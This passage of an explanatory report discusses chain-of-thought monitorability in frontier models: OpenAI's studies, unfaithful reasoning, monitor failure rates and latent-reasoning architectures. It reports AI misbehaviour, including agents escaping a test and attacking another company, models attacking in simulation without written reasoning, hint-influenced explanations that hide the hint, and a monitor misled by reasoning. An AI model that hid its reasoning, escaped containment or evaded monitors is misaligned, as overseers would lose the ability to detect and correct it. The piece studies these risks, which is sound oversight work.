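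The dispute also involved some of the people who had made the original request. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang signed the 2025 paper while working elsewhere and later joined OpenAI, which dismissed all three around the start of October 2026. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been pressing for industry-wide commitments on monitorability, and that Korbak believes this was why he lost his job. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. In a joint letter, they made a much firmer demand than the one in 2025, writing that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety.

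In November, OpenAI published a study of what had caused the decline. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models that had become better at predicting text could do more reasoning without writing, as could models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase models' control over what they write.

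The last finding fits poorly with the earlier research on controllability, in which reinforcement learning made openly available models more than ten times worse at controlling their reasoning. Evidently, results from one generation of models did not transfer well to the next. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, and Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Pachocki's team still concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. If so, refusing latent reasoning would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it.

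### Whether written reasoning deserves the effort

Readable text is useful only if it is related to the computation that produced the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that did not mention the hint were faithful by other measures.

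A model also doesn't need to write much to answer a simple question with a hint. Korbak and colleagues' argument relies mainly on tasks too hard to do that way, so these results don't refute it. But the results show that a chain of thought with no sign of misbehavior is weak evidence that the model isn't misbehaving.

A more troubling result comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which used one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report does not explain why or give the number of records. The monitor may have found the reasoning persuasive, or the two closely related models may have had the same blind spots, a problem Bowkis and colleagues warned about. In other experiments,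 reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed, so the benefit seems to depend a good deal on the monitor.

After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, investigators learned much of what had happened by reading the reasoning the agents had written. The reasoning was useful to them largely regardless of whether an automated monitor could have judged it correctly at the time.

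Latent reasoning might become acceptable if people could read the vectors, and there are small signs that this is possible. When Hao and colleagues converted one of Coconut's vectors back into tokens, they often found numbers from the middle of the calculation. OpenAI already uses probes, simple detectors of patterns in a model's internal activity, as the first layer of its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But a probe detects only what its designers trained it to find, whereas someone reading a chain of thought may notice a plan nobody had thought to look for. According to Understanding AI, research on models' internal workings has so far produced few practical ways to supervise models.

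### How to tell when it is too late

Korbak and colleagues made their request 14 months before the reports about Astra. Some of the people who would make the decisions had signed it, and few early researchers have had better access. The paper's requests match what OpenAI now measures and publishes fairly closely. An effect on what OpenAI builds is harder to find, though Pachocki says the company limited recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible. Nobody outside the company knows how much recurrent depth it would otherwise have used.

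The best measure of how much influence remains is probably how much performance a developer would lose by going back to models without recurrent depth. A developer could test this by training two models on the same budget, one with recurrent depth and one without. If the more readable model were only slightly worse, a company might still choose it. If it were a whole generation behind, an appeal to one company would probably fail, and only a rule that also bound its competitors could work. The existing estimates disagree. Kahn cites savings of 50 to 90 per cent, which suggest that the loss would be large. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate from Anthropic's model Fable that doubling a model's depth with repeats gains only 0.03 of a generation, but a language model's guess is poor evidence. Lock-in would also make going back harder over time.

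An easy return to the old architecture would not restore the safety benefit if a standard model could plan and carry out a long sabotage without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can check this by forbidding a model to write any reasoning and seeing which dangerous tasks it can still complete. Astra carried out attacks in simulation without writing out its reasoning, which suggests that models already don't need to do so for some tasks. According to Understanding AI, Astra still needs a chain of thought for harder problems.

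Complete latent reasoning still faces a technical obstacle. Language models learn to reason partly from text in which people wrote down their thoughts, and no similar record of human thoughts exists in vectors. Coconut failed when it was trained without written reasoning steps. If a large model learned to reason in vectors without those steps and did as well as a model that reasons in writing, that would show the obstacle was gone, and only developers' own commitments would then keep them from adopting complete latent reasoning.

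OpenAI has made some commitments of this kind. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it tests monitorability during training and before release, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This shows that OpenAI will delay a product for safety, but it does not say that monitorability was the reason. When it measured a substantial decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, it published the result, added more monitoring and released the model. If OpenAI set a public limit on how far monitorability may fall, and then gave up a more capable design to stay within it, that would be good evidence that researchers can still influence the choice.
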